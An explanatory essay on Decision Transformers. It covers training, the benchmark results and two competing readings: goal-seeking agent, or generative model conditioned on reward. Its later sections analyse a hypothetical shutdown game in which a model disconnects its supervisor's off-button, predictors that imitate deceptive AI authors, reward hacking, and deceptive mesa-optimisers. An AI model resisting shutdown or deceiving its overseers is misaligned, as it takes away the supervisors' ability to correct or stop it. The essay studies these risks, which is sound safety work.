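# Decision Transformers and Reward: Goal-Seeking Agents or Generative Models Conditioned on Return

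## How a Decision Transformer is trained and used

A Decision Transformer is a neural network that chooses actions in step-by-step tasks with a numerical reward, such as playing video games or controlling a simulated robot. It is trained on records of earlier attempts, good and bad. At each step of a record, it learns to predict the next action from the events so far and the total reward the attempt collected from that step on. After training, an operator who wants good behaviour enters a large reward in place of the recorded figure, and the network outputs the kind of action that went with that much reward in the data. *Decision Transformer* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2021) introduced the method and proposed it as a substitute for the usual algorithms of reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning that trains systems by reward.

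One can describe a Decision Transformer as an agent that pursues reward, since it tends to collect more when the operator asks for more. One can also describe it as a generative model, which learns the distribution of its data and can produce new samples from it, with reward as one more input. The choice of description affects how we expect the system to behave when its circumstances change, and how we compare it with systems whose parameters reward has shaped directly. Which description fits better depends partly on mechanical details, such as which piece of software subtracts the rewards received from the target return and which quantities the training loss covers.

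### Terms from reinforcement learning

A reinforcement learning task consists of states, actions and rewards. In Breakout, an Atari game in which the player bounces a ball against a wall of bricks, the state is what the screen shows, the actions are the moves of the paddle, and the player earns a reward for breaking a brick. The usual formal model, the Markov decision process, adds the probability $P(s' \mid s, a)$ of each next state $s'$ after action $a$ in state $s$, and a reward function $r = \mathcal{R}(s, a)$. One run through the task is an episode. The record of an episode, $(s_0, a_0, r_0, s_1, a_1, r_1, \ldots)$, is a trajectory, and the total of its rewards is the return. A policy is any mapping from what the system has observed to a probability distribution over actions. It need not involve a goal, so choosing moves by coin flip counts as a policy.

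Reinforcement learning conventionally looks for the policy with the highest expected return, which is the return averaged over the randomness in the environment and the policy. Policy gradient methods try actions and make each one more or less likely in proportion to the reward that followed. Value-based methods estimate the return to expect after each state or action, and favour the actions with high estimates. They usually learn these estimates by temporal-difference learning, which moves the estimate for one moment towards the reward just received plus the estimate for the next moment. A late reward therefore affects earlier estimates one step at a time.

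In offline reinforcement learning, the learner has a fixed set of trajectories and cannot try out actions to check its value estimates. The estimate for an action that never appears in the data may be far too high, and a procedure that looks for the highest estimate will tend to select such overestimated actions. Conservative Q-learning (CQL), which Chen and colleagues used as their main comparison, counters this by penalising the estimates for actions outside the data. Behaviour cloning uses no value estimates. It is supervised training to predict the recorded actions and ignores the rewards, so it copies both the good and bad actions of the data policy, the mixture of behaviour that produced the trajectories.

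### Training

A Decision Transformer is roughly behaviour cloning with one extra column in the data. Before training, a script goes through every trajectory and computes the return-to-go at each step, the reward still to come between that step and the end of the episode:

$$\hat{R}_t = \sum_{t'=t}^{T} r_{t'}$$

If an episode's rewards are 0, 1, 0 and 2, its returns-to-go are 3, 3, 2 and 2. These values can be computed only after the episode ends, when all its rewards are known. Chen and colleagues used returns-to-go instead of raw rewards because they wanted the network to generate actions based on future reward, and raw rewards carry information only about the past.

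The trajectory then becomes one sequence, $(\hat{R}_1, s_1, a_1, \hat{R}_2, s_2, a_2, \ldots)$. Each element is a token, the unit that a transformer (the type of network behind current language models) processes. A small learned layer turns each return, state or action into a vector of the same size. If the state is a screen, it passes through an image encoder first. The network then adds a second learned vector that marks the timestep. The input contains only the most recent $K$ timesteps, or $3K$ tokens. Chen and colleagues used $K = 30$ for most Atari games, 50 for the game Pong, and 20 for most simulated robots.

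Each position in the transformer computes its output from a weighted mixture of positions, which a causal mask restricts to the current position and earlier ones. The prediction of the action $a_t$ therefore draws only on $\hat{R}_t$, $s_t$ and everything before them. The return-to-go deliberately includes information about the future, since it appears before the action but summarises later events. The network can learn how an action relates to its distant consequences only through this number.

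The loss compares the predicted action with the recorded one. For discrete actions, such as joystick moves, it is the cross-entropy, which is lower when the model gives the recorded action a higher probability. For continuous actions, such as joint torques, it is the squared error. Training adjusts the network to reduce the average loss over timesteps. No term in the loss goes up or down with reward. A bad move from a lost game counts as much as a good move from a record score, because each is a correct example of the action taken given the return that followed.

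In a small enough world the same information would fit in a table. Srivastava, Shyam and colleagues (2019), in *Training Agents using Upside-Down Reinforcement Learning*, who built a direct ancestor of the Decision Transformer, write the quantity to learn as a ratio of counts:

$$B(a, s, d^r, d^h) = \frac{N^a(s, d^r, d^h)}{N(s, d^r, d^h)}$$

The denominator counts the recorded stretches of behaviour that start in state $s$, last $d^h$ steps and collect a reward of exactly $d^r$. The numerator counts how many of these began with action $a$. A network compresses this table and, more importantly, extrapolates to combinations of state and return that the data do not contain. The counts alone do not determine these extrapolations.

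### Running the trained network

At run time, the future rewards needed to compute a return-to-go are not yet known, so the operator supplies an initial value, called the target return. A short program places it before the starting state and passes both to the network, which outputs an action. The environment carries out the action and produces a new state and a reward. The program subtracts the reward from the current return-to-go, appends the result and the new state to the sequence, and calls the network again, repeating until the episode ends. In Breakout, for example, if the target return is 90 and the first reward is 1, the next return-to-go is 89.

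The subtraction is a single line in Chen and colleagues' pseudocode, in the evaluation loop and outside the function that defines the network. The network doesn't choose the target return or update it. If the program stopped subtracting, the network would still produce actions, but in response to a number that no longer matched the episode. So when a large early reward lowers the return requested for the rest of the episode, ordinary code makes that adjustment, and the network has learned only how to map the requested return to an action.

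Choosing the target return takes some judgement. For the Atari games, Chen and colleagues set it near the highest return in the data for Breakout and Pong, and at about five times the highest for Qbert and Seaquest. For the simulated robots, they based the target on expert performance, except for HalfCheetah, where half of expert performance worked better because the data contained lower returns. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) write in *Beyond Autoregressive RTG* that practitioners generally set the target above the theoretical maximum, and that setting it too high or too low harms performance. Researchers have separately measured how closely the achieved return matches the requested one.

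### The shortest-path example

Chen and colleagues introduce the idea with the toy problem of finding the shortest route to a goal node in a directed graph. The reward is 0 at the goal and −1 at every step elsewhere, so the return-to-go at a node is minus the number of steps that the walk still took to get to the goal. The training data were 1,000 walks of ten steps each on a graph of 20 nodes, with steps chosen at random rather than to reach the goal.

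Suppose two of the walks reached the goal G. One went S, A, B, C, G, with returns-to-go of −4, −3, −2, −1 and 0. The other went T, A, G, with −2, −1 and 0. If the model starts at S with a target of −4, it should repeat the first walk. After the step to A, the program computes the new target as −4 − (−1) = −3, and the walk with a return-to-go of −3 at A moved next to B. If the model starts at S with a target of −2, which no walk from S achieved, the result depends on generalisation. If the network still moves to A, the target becomes −1, and the walk with a return-to-go of −1 at A moved straight to G. The route S, A, G appears in neither walk. Joining pieces of different trajectories in this way is called stitching.

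In the experiment, the generated paths came close to the optimal lengths, and 15.8% of them were original in this sense, while the rest followed a segment that some random walk had already contained. The method therefore produces good routes from random walks without a value function or a planner. But unlike the model in the benchmarks, the toy model predicts returns as well as actions and sets its own target return. At each node, it multiplies the network's probability for each return by a hand-written preference for short paths, proportional to $T + 1 - k$ for a path of $k$ steps and raised to the tenth power. With $T = 10$, a path of one step gets 1,024 times the weight of a path of six. The preference for high returns thus comes from the researchers' formula, which is applied to the network's estimate of which returns are realistic.

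### What the network predicts, and what fuller models predict

Chen and colleagues set out to study generative trajectory modelling, which they define as modelling the joint distribution of states, actions and rewards. This requires a network to assign a probability to each state, return and action given the earlier tokens, but the standard Decision Transformer's loss covers only the actions. The framework also allows the model to predict states or returns, though Chen and colleagues report that adding these predictions brought no improvement. The standard Decision Transformer therefore has no output that estimates the next state or the probability of a given return, and it cannot produce a trajectory unless an environment supplies the states and rewards.

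For continuous actions, the choice of loss further limits how well the label "generative model" fits. A network that minimises squared error converges on the average of the recorded actions for a given input. *Reinforcement Learning Upside Down* (Schmidhuber, 2019) gives the example of two equally long paths around an obstacle, one to the left and one to the right. With discrete moves, the network can learn a 50% probability for each and sample from that distribution. With a continuous steering angle and squared error, it would learn the mean, which points at the obstacle. The label therefore suits the Atari version better than the robot version, though even the Atari version is a generative model only of actions given everything else.

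Two related models fit the label more fully. One is the Trajectory Transformer, which Janner, Li and Levine (2021) developed at the same time as the Decision Transformer and described in *Offline Reinforcement Learning as One Big Sequence Modeling Problem*. It divides every dimension of the state and action into discrete bins, so a state of $N$ dimensions, an action of $M$ dimensions and the reward give $N + M + 1$ tokens per step. The training objective includes the log-probability of every token, so the network can continue a trajectory by itself. To act, it uses beam search, a language-processing method that extends several candidate sequences in parallel and keeps the best few. Keeping the most probable sequences produces imitation, and if the sequence also begins with a desired final state, the same search produces goal-reaching. To maximise reward, Janner and colleagues rank the candidates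 by predicted reward so far plus a predicted reward-to-go, and they concede that the result looks like a fairly simple planning algorithm. The network is built and trained in basically the same way for all these uses, and the maximising happens in the search procedure.

Lee, Nachum and colleagues (2022), in *Multi-Game Decision Transformers*, trained a single network of 200 million parameters on 41 Atari games, using records from every stage of another system's training, novice play and expert play together. Their model predicts returns, actions and rewards, but not the next screen. They also moved the return token behind the observation, so that the network can predict the return from what it has just observed. At run time the program samples a return at each step with log-probability proportional to

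$$\log P_\theta(R_t \mid \ldots) + \kappa\,\frac{R_t - R_{low}}{R_{high} - R_{low}}, \qquad \kappa = 10,$$

and then samples an action given that return. The added term favours the top of the range over the bottom by a factor of $e^{10}$, about 22,000, while the network's own estimate holds the choice to plausible values. Lee and colleagues stress that this changes nothing in training. The model reached 126% of human performance on their aggregate measure, against 101% for the data it learned from, although they could afford only one training run and networks specialised in single games still did better.

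| Model | Trained to predict | Source of the high return at run time |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Decision Transformer on the benchmarks | actions | a figure that the operator enters |
| Shortest-path version | actions, returns | a hand-written preference for short paths |
| Trajectory Transformer | states, actions, rewards, reward-to-go | a search that keeps the highest predicted totals |
| Multi-Game Decision Transformer | returns, actions, rewards | weighted sampling of predicted returns |

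In each row, the push towards high reward comes from something added when the model runs. This engineering fact does not settle how to describe the running combination of network and program.

### The original results

The 2021 benchmarks fall into three groups. The Atari test used 1% of the DQN-replay dataset, or 500,000 of the 50 million transitions an earlier game-playing agent went through in training. A score of 0 represents random play and 100 a professional gamer. In the Gym tests, from a standard collection called D4RL, simulated robots must run or hop. The training data come from mediocre policies ("medium"), from the whole learning history of such a policy ("medium-replay"), or from a mixture of mediocre and expert behaviour ("medium-expert"), and a score of 100 represents an expert. In Key-to-Door, a grid world, the agent must pick up a key in the first room to earn a reward at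 a door two rooms later. The training data are random walks, and the score is the success rate.

Chen and colleagues also tested whether their network did more than imitate the best part of the data, by running behaviour cloning on only the top fraction of that data by return. The table gives their figures for the top 10%, except in Key-to-Door, where they used only the successful episodes.

| Test | Decision Transformer | Cloning the best only | Cloning everything | CQL |
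| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Breakout | 267.5 | 28.5 | 138.9 | 211.1 |
| Qbert | 15.4 | 6.6 | 17.3 | 104.2 |
| Pong | 106.1 | 2.5 | 85.2 | 111.9 |
| Seaquest | 2.5 | 1.1 | 2.1 | 1.7 |
| Gym, mean of eight medium and medium-replay sets | 56.1 | 56.7 | 39.5 | 43.5 |
| Key-to-Door, 1,000 walks | 71.8% | 69.9% | 1.4% | 13.1% |
| Key-to-Door, 10,000 walks | 94.6% | 95.1% | 1.6% | 13.3% |

The Decision Transformer did well against CQL for such a simple method, though it lost badly in Qbert. It averaged 74.7 to CQL's 63.9 over the nine main Gym datasets, including medium-expert. The Atari ranking is less certain because the scores come from only three training runs per game, and the Breakout score has a spread of 97.5. The two methods differed more when Chen and colleagues withheld all reward until the last step of an episode. CQL's score for the hopping robot on medium-expert data fell from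 111.0 to 9.0, while the Decision Transformer's hardly changed, from 107.6 to 107.3. Its stability is expected, since the first return-to-go is the same however late the reward arrives.

The comparison with selective cloning bears on whether the network is a goal-seeking agent or a generative model conditioned on return. The two methods perform almost equally well on the robot tasks and in Key-to-Door, which suggests that asking for a high return does about the same as throwing away the poor trajectories and copying the rest. The Decision Transformer does better on the Atari games. Chen and colleagues attribute this to scarce data, since a tenth of a small dataset is too little to learn from, while the Decision Transformer also learns about the game from the poor trajectories. They also point out that finding the best fraction of trajectories to keep for selective cloning takes trials in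 the real environment.

### Where the method stands in 2025 and 2026

The Decision Transformer's advantage has since shrunk. Bhargava and colleagues, in *When should we prefer Decision Transformers for Offline Reinforcement Learning?* (2023), recommended it for sparse rewards and low-quality data. Omori, Dong and Ross, in *Should We Ever Prefer Decision Transformer for Offline Reinforcement Learning?* (2025), tested selective cloning in the same settings, training a small conventional network on only the best trajectories. It beat the Decision Transformer on seven of nine Gym datasets with end-of-episode rewards, averaging 78.2 against 75.4. On two robot-arm tasks, its mean success rate was 0.89 against 0.86. These margins are small compared with the spread between runs, but the simpler method also had about half the parameters and trained in a third of the time. Omori and colleagues suggest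 that when reward comes only at the end, the return-to-go only marks which trajectories were good or bad, so a network that reads it should end up close to one trained only on the good ones. But in their experiments, a Decision Transformer trained only on the top trajectories averaged 72.9, a little below the one trained on all the data, so the poor trajectories seem to have been somewhat useful.

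When rewards arrive at every step, the original Decision Transformer now ranks in the middle of comparable methods. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupling Return-to-Go for Efficient Decision Transformer*, compare methods on the nine Gym datasets. Averaging their figures gives 75.0 for the Decision Transformer, 75.3 and 77.0 for two value-based methods from 2021 (TD3+BC and IQL), and 82.6 for their own revision. The difference between one return-to-go and the next is the reward received in between, so the earlier returns-to-go only record past rewards. In the standard setting, the states and actions already contain everything relevant about the past, and only the latest return-to-go adds information about the future. Wang and colleagues therefore remove the returns, which made up a third of the original model's tokens, from the sequence and use only the latest one to adjust the network's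 output just before it predicts the action. Their later design, in *Beyond Autoregressive RTG*, also removes the return token from the sequence.

Two new variants, *Decision Titan* (2026) and *DT-JEPA* (2026), appeared in October 2026. A textbook, *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), gives the family a chapter and lists stitching as its central limitation. The closest relative in large-scale robotics conditions on advantage instead of return. Advantage measures how much better an action is than the average expected from that state. In *$\pi^{*}_{0.6}$*, Physical Intelligence (2025) trained a robot model this way to fold laundry, assemble boxes and make espresso, and reported that the method more than doubled throughput and roughly halved failures on some of the hardest tasks. *Learning from Fleet Experience* (2026), a study with 96 robots, uses the same method as a baseline, labeling frames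 above the 70th percentile of advantage as positive and feeding the label to the policy. These labels require a learned value function, a component that the Decision Transformer was designed to do without.

### Ancestors

Conditioning on reward predates the Decision Transformer by about two years. Schmidhuber proposed upside-down reinforcement learning, in which reward is an input rather than something to predict, given as a command such as "get so much reward within so much time". Srivastava and colleagues turned this into a working algorithm that alternates between supervised training and running new episodes under more ambitious commands. They state that the agent learns to follow commands rather than to maximise expected return, and that it achieves high returns when commanded to do so.

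Kumar, Peng and Levine independently reached much the same design in *Reward-Conditioned Policies* (2019). They reasoned that a mediocre trajectory is a perfect demonstration of how to obtain a mediocre return, so every trajectory can be used to teach a policy to match a return, even if it is useless for teaching it to maximise one. They found that conditioning on the advantage worked better than conditioning on the return. Because the loss covers only actions, the network learns to use the target only if that helps it predict them. They therefore designed the network so that the target multiplies its intermediate layers, which prevents the network from ignoring it. They acknowledged that their method still performed significantly worse than the best reinforcement learning methods of the time. In the framework of *All You Need Is Supervised Learning* (2022), a command that contains only a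 desired return gives reward-conditioned policies, and an empty command gives behaviour cloning.

Chen and colleagues added the transformer and the long history. Cutting the history to a single step lowered the Breakout score from 267.5 to 73.9 and the Pong score from 106.1 to 2.5. They suggest that the earlier steps help the network identify which of the many policies in the data generated the sequence. If so, the return-to-go is one of several inputs the network uses to identify the policy and predict its next action.

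### Three readings of "pursues reward"

*Decision Transformer* states in its abstract that the model "simply outputs the optimal actions" and, one sentence later, that it can generate actions that "achieve the desired return". These are different claims, but people debating whether such a model pursues reward often conflate them with each other and with a third, about the network's internals.

"Pursues reward" can mean that the system maximises expected return by choosing the available action with the highest average return. Such a reward maximiser ignores any target it is given. With a target of 20 in Breakout, it would still try to score 90 if 90 were achievable. The Decision Transformer's loss does not train it to maximise return, and the model does not compare actions by expected return when it runs. It could still behave like a maximiser if the target were high enough and the environment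 suitable, and the conditions for that are a mathematical question.

The phrase can also mean that the system, which includes both the network and the program that subtracts rewards from the target, steers towards the requested return. If it does, raising or lowering the target raises or lowers the total reward collected, and after an unexpected reward halfway through, the later actions adjust to the smaller remainder. Observers can test this from the system's behaviour without assuming anything about what happens in the network. A system may steer well without maximising anything, for example when it gets a low score because a low score was requested.

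The phrase can also mean that the network internally represents reward as something to obtain. The requested return enters the network, and the activations must carry it if it is to affect the action. Representing it as something to obtain would take more, for instance an internal estimate of where each action leads and a comparison of that estimate with the requested return. A toy world from Srivastava and colleagues shows that steering requires none of this. The policy is a table with four lines. When the request is a return of 1 in two steps from the first state, the table gives an action with a reward of 2. The surrounding program then changes the request to −1 in one step, and the table gives an action with a reward of −1. The total is 1, as requested, although the table contains no estimates. A transformer with a million parameters might work like a compressed version of that table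 or might compute something closer to a plan, and the two could produce the same actions on the recorded data.

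## The case that it is a generative model that takes reward as an input

With unlimited data and a flexible enough network, the probability a Decision Transformer assigns to an action converges on how often that action came next in the recorded cases with the same state and return. This is a ratio of counts like the one in Srivastava and colleagues' table. People who call the system a generative model base their case on this frequency, because it depends on what the recorded players usually did as well as on what worked.

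### The formula for an action given a return

Let $s$ be the current state together with the history the network reads, $a$ an action, and $R$ the requested return-to-go. One can write the share of cases in $s$ that combine action $a$ with return $R$ in two ways:

$$P(a \mid s, R)\,P(R \mid s) = P(R \mid s, a)\,P(a \mid s)$$

Dividing both sides by $P(R \mid s)$ gives the probability that the trained network should output:

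$$P(a \mid s, R) = P(a \mid s)\,\frac{P(R \mid s, a)}{P(R \mid s)}$$

This is Bayes' rule. *When does return-conditioned supervised learning work for offline reinforcement learning?* (Brandfonbrener, Bietti and colleagues, 2022) derives it for every method that clones actions given a return. *A Provable Approach for End-to-End Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wachi, Miyaguchi and colleagues, 2025) restates it for continuous returns, using probability densities. The term $P(a \mid s)$ is the data policy, which the model would imitate if nobody specified a return. The fraction is how often the return followed this action in that state, divided by how often it followed any action there. Its denominator is the same for every action, so the probability of an action is proportional to $P(R \mid s, a)$ times $P(a \mid s)$.

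An action that is rare in the data therefore starts at a disadvantage, even if it is very good. Brandfonbrener and colleagues give an example with two actions, which I state here with their free parameter set to 1%.

In a game with two actions, the good action pays 1 with a probability of 99% and the bad action pays 1 with a probability of 1%. The recorded players chose the good action only 1% of the time, but a payoff of 1 is 99 times as likely after the good action as after the bad one. Among recorded games that paid 1, the two actions are therefore equally common. If the operator requests a return of 1, the model picks the good action half the time and earns 0.5 on average. Copying the recorded players would earn about 0.02 on average, and a reward maximiser would earn 0.99.

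The term $P(R \mid s, a)$ also depends on the recorded players, because it measures how often the return followed when they continued as usual after the action. An action that makes a high return possible still gets a low probability if few players who took it went on to achieve that return. In another example from Brandfonbrener and colleagues, each success after the better of two opening moves earns a full point, but the players succeeded only 10% of the time. Each success after the worse move earns half a point, and the players succeeded 50% of the time. By their figures, a return of 3 followed the worse move about 16 times as often as the better one, so a request for 3 points makes the model more likely to choose the worse move. A request favours the better move only when it exceeds half the number of steps in the episode. For an episode of 20 steps, at most one recorded game in ten billion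 would show such a return.

The formula also limits how far a request can move the model away from its data. Since $P(R \mid s, a)$ cannot exceed 1,

$$P(a \mid s, R) \le \frac{P(a \mid s)}{P(R \mid s)}$$

If half the recorded episodes reach the requested return, conditioning on that return can at most double the probability of any action. If only one episode in a thousand reaches it, the probability can rise up to a thousandfold. Requests for common returns therefore keep the model close to the policy that generated the data, while requests for rare returns may move it far from that policy.

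### The shutdown game

*Predictive model agents are sort of corrigible* (Raymond D, 2024) applies this reasoning to a case in which the highest reward requires bad conduct. ("Corrigible" in AI safety describes a system that does not resist correction or shutdown.) Player 1 plays an Atari game for a high score. Player 2 supervises, and in 1% of games presses a button that cuts Player 1's reward to zero and ends its play. Player 1 can disconnect the button without penalty while taking any other action. The policy with the highest expected return disconnects it as soon as possible, and Raymond D expects normal reinforcement learning to learn that policy.

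Suppose that 1% of the recorded players disconnect the button, that players win half the games the supervisor leaves alone, and that disconnecting has nothing to do with skill. In 20,000 recorded games, the numbers would be:

| Button | Games | Shut down | Won |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Disconnected | 200 | 0 | 100 |
| Left connected | 19,800 | 198 | 9,801 |

Of the 9,901 wins, 100 (1.01%) went to players who disconnected the button, so asking the model for a win raises its rate of disconnection from 1% to 1.01%. A reward maximiser would disconnect the button every time, because doing so gives a 50% chance of winning, compared with 49.5% for leaving it connected.

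The model can still learn to play well under the same formula. Suppose 20% of players make a strong move and win 90% of their games, while the rest win 40%. Half of all games then end in a win, and 36% of the winners made the strong move, so a model asked for a win makes that move nearly twice as often. Disconnecting the button makes too little difference to the outcome to be much more common among winners. Raymond D concludes that a system can learn to score well without learning to resist shutdown.

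The model copies bad habits for the same reason. In the discussion below the post, Raymond D imagines a game in which 99% of recorded players start by pressing a button that has a 1% chance of destroying them. Almost all the winners pressed it too, so a model conditioned on winning will press it, even though doing so doesn't help it win.

The model's restraint in the shutdown game also depends on the threat being mild. If the supervisor shuts down a larger share of the connected games and the other numbers stay the same, the formula gives:

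| Connected games shut down | Disconnection when the operator requests a win |
| --- | --- |
| 1% | 1.01% |
| 50% | 2.0% |
| 90% | 9.2% |
| 99% | 50.3% |

The source of the data matters even more. One commenter points out that if the trajectories come from another reinforcement learning algorithm, they already reflect that algorithm's optimisation. A model trained on records of a system that had learned to disconnect the button in 99% of games would do so about 99% of the time. Raymond D also grants that the argument assumes no correlation between disconnecting and playing style. If experts disconnect more often than beginners, a model conditioned on an expert's score will disconnect more often too.

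Small errors can add up too, because the network chooses an action at every step. If it overestimates the chance of disconnection by 0.1 percentage points at each of 1,000 steps, it will disconnect in about 63% of games. Raymond D suggests lowering the sampling temperature, which shifts probability from unlikely actions to likely ones. Halving the temperature would turn a probability of 0.1% into about 0.0001%, and the chance of disconnecting at some point in 1,000 steps would fall to about 0.1%. Raymond D expects this to do little harm to the rest of the play, but reports no experiment.

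### Restraint copied from people

*Safety considerations for online generative modeling* (Marks, 2022) makes a broader argument from imitation, using image generation as an analogy. If a program adjusts an image to maximize a classifier's score for "cat", the result is a jumble of whiskers, ears and fur. A generative model trained on captioned images and given the caption "cat" produces an ordinary cat, because it samples images like those in its data. Marks hopes that conditioning on reward will likewise produce ordinary behaviour that scores well.

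Marks's main example is a vase. Human operators know that people dislike broken vases, so their records contain no case of someone knocking one over. If the reward function does not mention vases, a reward maximiser has no reason to avoid them, but a model of the human records still gives a very low probability to knocking one over. Marks extends the argument to deception, resisting shutdown, and reward hacking, which means gaining reward through a loophole the designers did not intend. Training on existing records also avoids the breakages that a system learning by trial and error might cause before it learned not to knock vases over.

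The argument requires records of people behaving well. Marks writes that the training data typically come from humans. But the Atari records that Chen and colleagues used came from an earlier game-playing agent, and their Key-to-Door records were random walks, so neither contains human restraint for a model to copy. Marks thinks people could supply a safe baseline for tending a kitchen or running a company, but is less sure about managing a power grid. He also expects a model of human behaviour to do little better than the best humans, so he proposes further training on the model's own attempts.

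A commenter raises a familiar problem with behaviour cloning. If a small error takes the model close to the vase, where the human operators never went, the records contain no examples of what to do there. Marks accepts that this is a problem, but as weak evidence on the other side he notes that the image generator DALL-E 2 still produces normal-looking pictures from gibberish, and that the language model GPT-3 tries to continue nonsense in a normal way. But a normal-looking output is not necessarily a safe action. He adds that good and bad behaviour may differ by only a small change in the action probabilities, in which case a slight modelling error could produce deception or reward hacking. He presents all this as argument sketches, and proposes testing them with experiments in small grid worlds.

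### Targets that only a rare action can reach

In the replies to Raymond D, a commenter changes the shutdown game so that the supervisor may press the button at any timestep and the operator requests a very high score. Suppose the chance of a press is 1% per step, and 1% of recorded players disconnect the button at the start. If the requested score takes 100 steps, a player who leaves the button connected has a 37% chance of lasting that long, and 2.7% of all players who reach the score will have disconnected it. If the score takes 1,000 steps, the chance of lasting falls to 0.004%. Still only 1% of all players disconnect the button, but they now make up 99.6% of those who reach the score. The commenter concludes that Decision Transformers will rarely respond to rare threats but can learn to get past rare bottlenecks.

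The commenter is considering a score higher than any in the data. The formula is undefined for such a score because it divides zero by zero, and Wachi and colleagues apply it only where it is well defined. The network still outputs an action, which depends on how it generalises. The commenter argues that if the data show clearly enough how shutdowns work, a network that generalises well could infer that a very high score requires disconnecting the button. Raymond D replies that the network might still not output that action, because an action's probability depends on how common it is as well as on what it achieves.

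If the network extrapolates in line with the formula, the commenter is right. In the 1,000-step game, disconnecting makes the score about 23,000 times as likely, which easily outweighs a starting probability of 1%. The network might instead repeat the habits of the best recorded players. Raymond D admits confusion about how such models generalise and considers this at least partly an empirical question. The commenter worries that in practice people will request unprecedented outcomes, on purpose or by accident, and that some of these will be hard to reach without resisting control.

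The original post concedes that its result would probably fail if the supervisor needed two successive actions to shut the player down. The formula suggests why. After the supervisor's first action, the player is in a state where shutdown is likely, and the network predicts what winners did from there. If 99% of connected games in that state end in shutdown and 1% of players disconnect, requesting a win raises the probability of disconnecting to about 50%. If 10% of the recorded players disconnected in response to the first action, the probability is 92%.

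### What an unlikely request implies

Asking for a rare outcome can also change which kind of player the model imitates. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (Hubinger et al., 2023) examines this problem for large language models, which it treats as predictors of what one would observe in the world. In its example, an exceptionally strong game of chess in 1990 most likely came from an outstanding human player, but by 2022 such a game almost certainly came from a computer. A predictor conditioned on a strong enough game should therefore predict a computer's moves, even if the user had a human in mind.

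The effect is easy to reproduce with returns. Suppose one in 10,000 recorded players exploits a bug that guarantees any score, and the rest play honestly.

| Honest players who reach the requested score | Bug exploiters among all who reach it |
| --- | --- |
| 1 in 2 | 0.02% |
| 1 in 100 | 1% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 50% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 91% |

Hubinger and colleagues are concerned with a much more dangerous source, a deceptive AI. Suppose a user conditions a powerful predictor on a document appearing within a year that fully solves AI alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue what people intend. Human researchers are unlikely to find a solution so quickly. If the predictor gives a higher probability to a deceptive AI having written the document to manipulate its readers, it outputs its prediction of what such an AI would write. This can happen even if the training data contains no examples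 of a deceptive AI, as long as the predictor gives some probability to one existing.

This argument requires a predictor with broad knowledge of the world. A network trained only on Breakout has no basis for modeling deceptive authors, though it could still imitate players who exploit a bug. Requests for extreme returns can also simply fail, as Chen and colleagues' request in Qbert did.

Hubinger and colleagues also show how a language model can satisfy the wording of a request without giving the user what they wanted. They gave a version of GPT-3.5 a title announcing a full solution to the alignment problem, and it wrote that no single solution exists, as a real document with that title might well. When they changed the title to that of a technical report from ARC, an alignment research group, the model attempted a solution. These were single samples from a model already trained on human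 feedback, so they illustrate the idea but don't properly test it.

One suggestion from Hubinger and colleagues is to ask the model for less. Users would try a series of increasingly unlikely conditions, measure how well the model performs under each, and stop when performance no longer improves. Decision Transformers suit this approach because the operator can set the exact level of reward, and Hubinger and colleagues compare this use to a quantiliser, which samples from the best-scoring fraction of ordinary behaviour. But the same control makes it easy to request far more than the model can deliver, and they consider Decision Transformers more dangerous than normal reinforcement learning when the user is careless. Wang, Liu and colleagues describe setting the target above the theoretical maximum as general practice, which is the kind of request Hubinger and colleagues warn against.

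### Whether the goal belongs to the network

In reply to a commenter, Marks argues that a Decision Transformer imitates past episodes that got reward $R$, rather than choosing actions to maximise the probability of getting $R$. In the shutdown game, a model that maximised this probability would always disconnect the button, while one that imitated past episodes would do so 1.01% of the time.

On this view, the network is a simulator, a system that can reproduce many kinds of player without being any of them. Since the loss treats good and bad play alike, nothing in the network's parameters favours a high return until the operator requests one. If the resulting play looks goal-directed, the goal belongs to the kind of player the request selects. Reinforcement learning instead pushes the whole network towards high-scoring behaviour, so it may be simpler for the network to become a high-scoring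 player than to keep modelling all the others. One proponent gives about a 45% chance that Decision Transformers are a much safer form of trial and error than reinforcement learning, but offers no calculation.

A related argument concerns instrumental actions, which are valuable only because they serve a later goal. An agent that receives reward only after thousands of steps must learn a policy consisting almost entirely of such actions. A Decision Transformer receives a separate error signal for each predicted action, and the recorded trajectory stays the same whatever the network outputs. The network cannot influence what happens next to make later predictions easier, so training gives it no direct incentive to do so. The behaviour it reproduces can still be instrumental, such as picking up a key to open a door two rooms later. Proponents therefore distinguish goal-directed behaviour in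 the output from a goal held by the network.

Researchers can test this distinction because a network with its own goal would have to predict inaccurately somewhere, and its errors would favour that goal. In the shutdown game, disconnecting the button in 5% of games when the formula gives 1.01% would be a warning sign. It could also be an ordinary modelling error, so researchers would need to find errors that favour the same goal across many situations. No finite set of tests can rule out a goal that affects behaviour only in untested situations.

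Hubinger and colleagues are fairly optimistic that a network trained on prediction will really pursue prediction. They argue that prediction is a simple objective, so it is easier to train a network to pursue it than to pursue a more complicated goal. But they also say a language model might turn out to be a collection of rules of thumb, a simulator, or a deceptive agent seeking power, among other things. They warn that if all we know about a model is that it was trained on prediction, its behaviour outside the training data could be anything.

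Critics ask how much safety is gained even if the network is only a simulator. A simulated player that deceives its supervisor takes the same actions as a real one, with the same effects. A capable enough simulated agent might even treat the network as part of its environment and act to keep the simulation running. The simulator argument is therefore reassuring only to the extent that the data and the request select harmless behaviour.

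Marks concedes that generative modelling leaves many concerns about inner goals unresolved. His example is a deceptively aligned mesa-optimiser, a trained network that searches internally for ways to achieve a goal and behaves well during training because doing so serves that goal. Such a network could match the recorded frequencies throughout training and still act differently later. Marks suggests that the risk depends on the architecture, and leaves open how likely a transformer is to become such a network through training.

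## The case that it pursues the return it is asked for

People who think a Decision Transformer pursues a goal can accept that its network learns how often each action came next in the data. They argue that having a goal depends on what a system does, not on its training loss. If the model scores about 20 when the operator asks for 20 and about 90 when the operator asks for 90, then on this view it pursues the requested return, like a person playing to reach a set score. The argument assumes that the model can generate actions that achieve the requested return, as Chen and colleagues claim.

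### Attributing goals from behaviour

This argument usually rests on the philosopher Daniel Dennett's intentional stance, the strategy of treating a system as if it were a rational agent whose beliefs and desires governed its actions. On his account, we are justified in attributing a goal to a system to the extent that doing so helps us predict its behaviour. If the model follows its requests, someone who knows the rules of Breakout and the requested score can estimate how a run will end without examining the network's weights.

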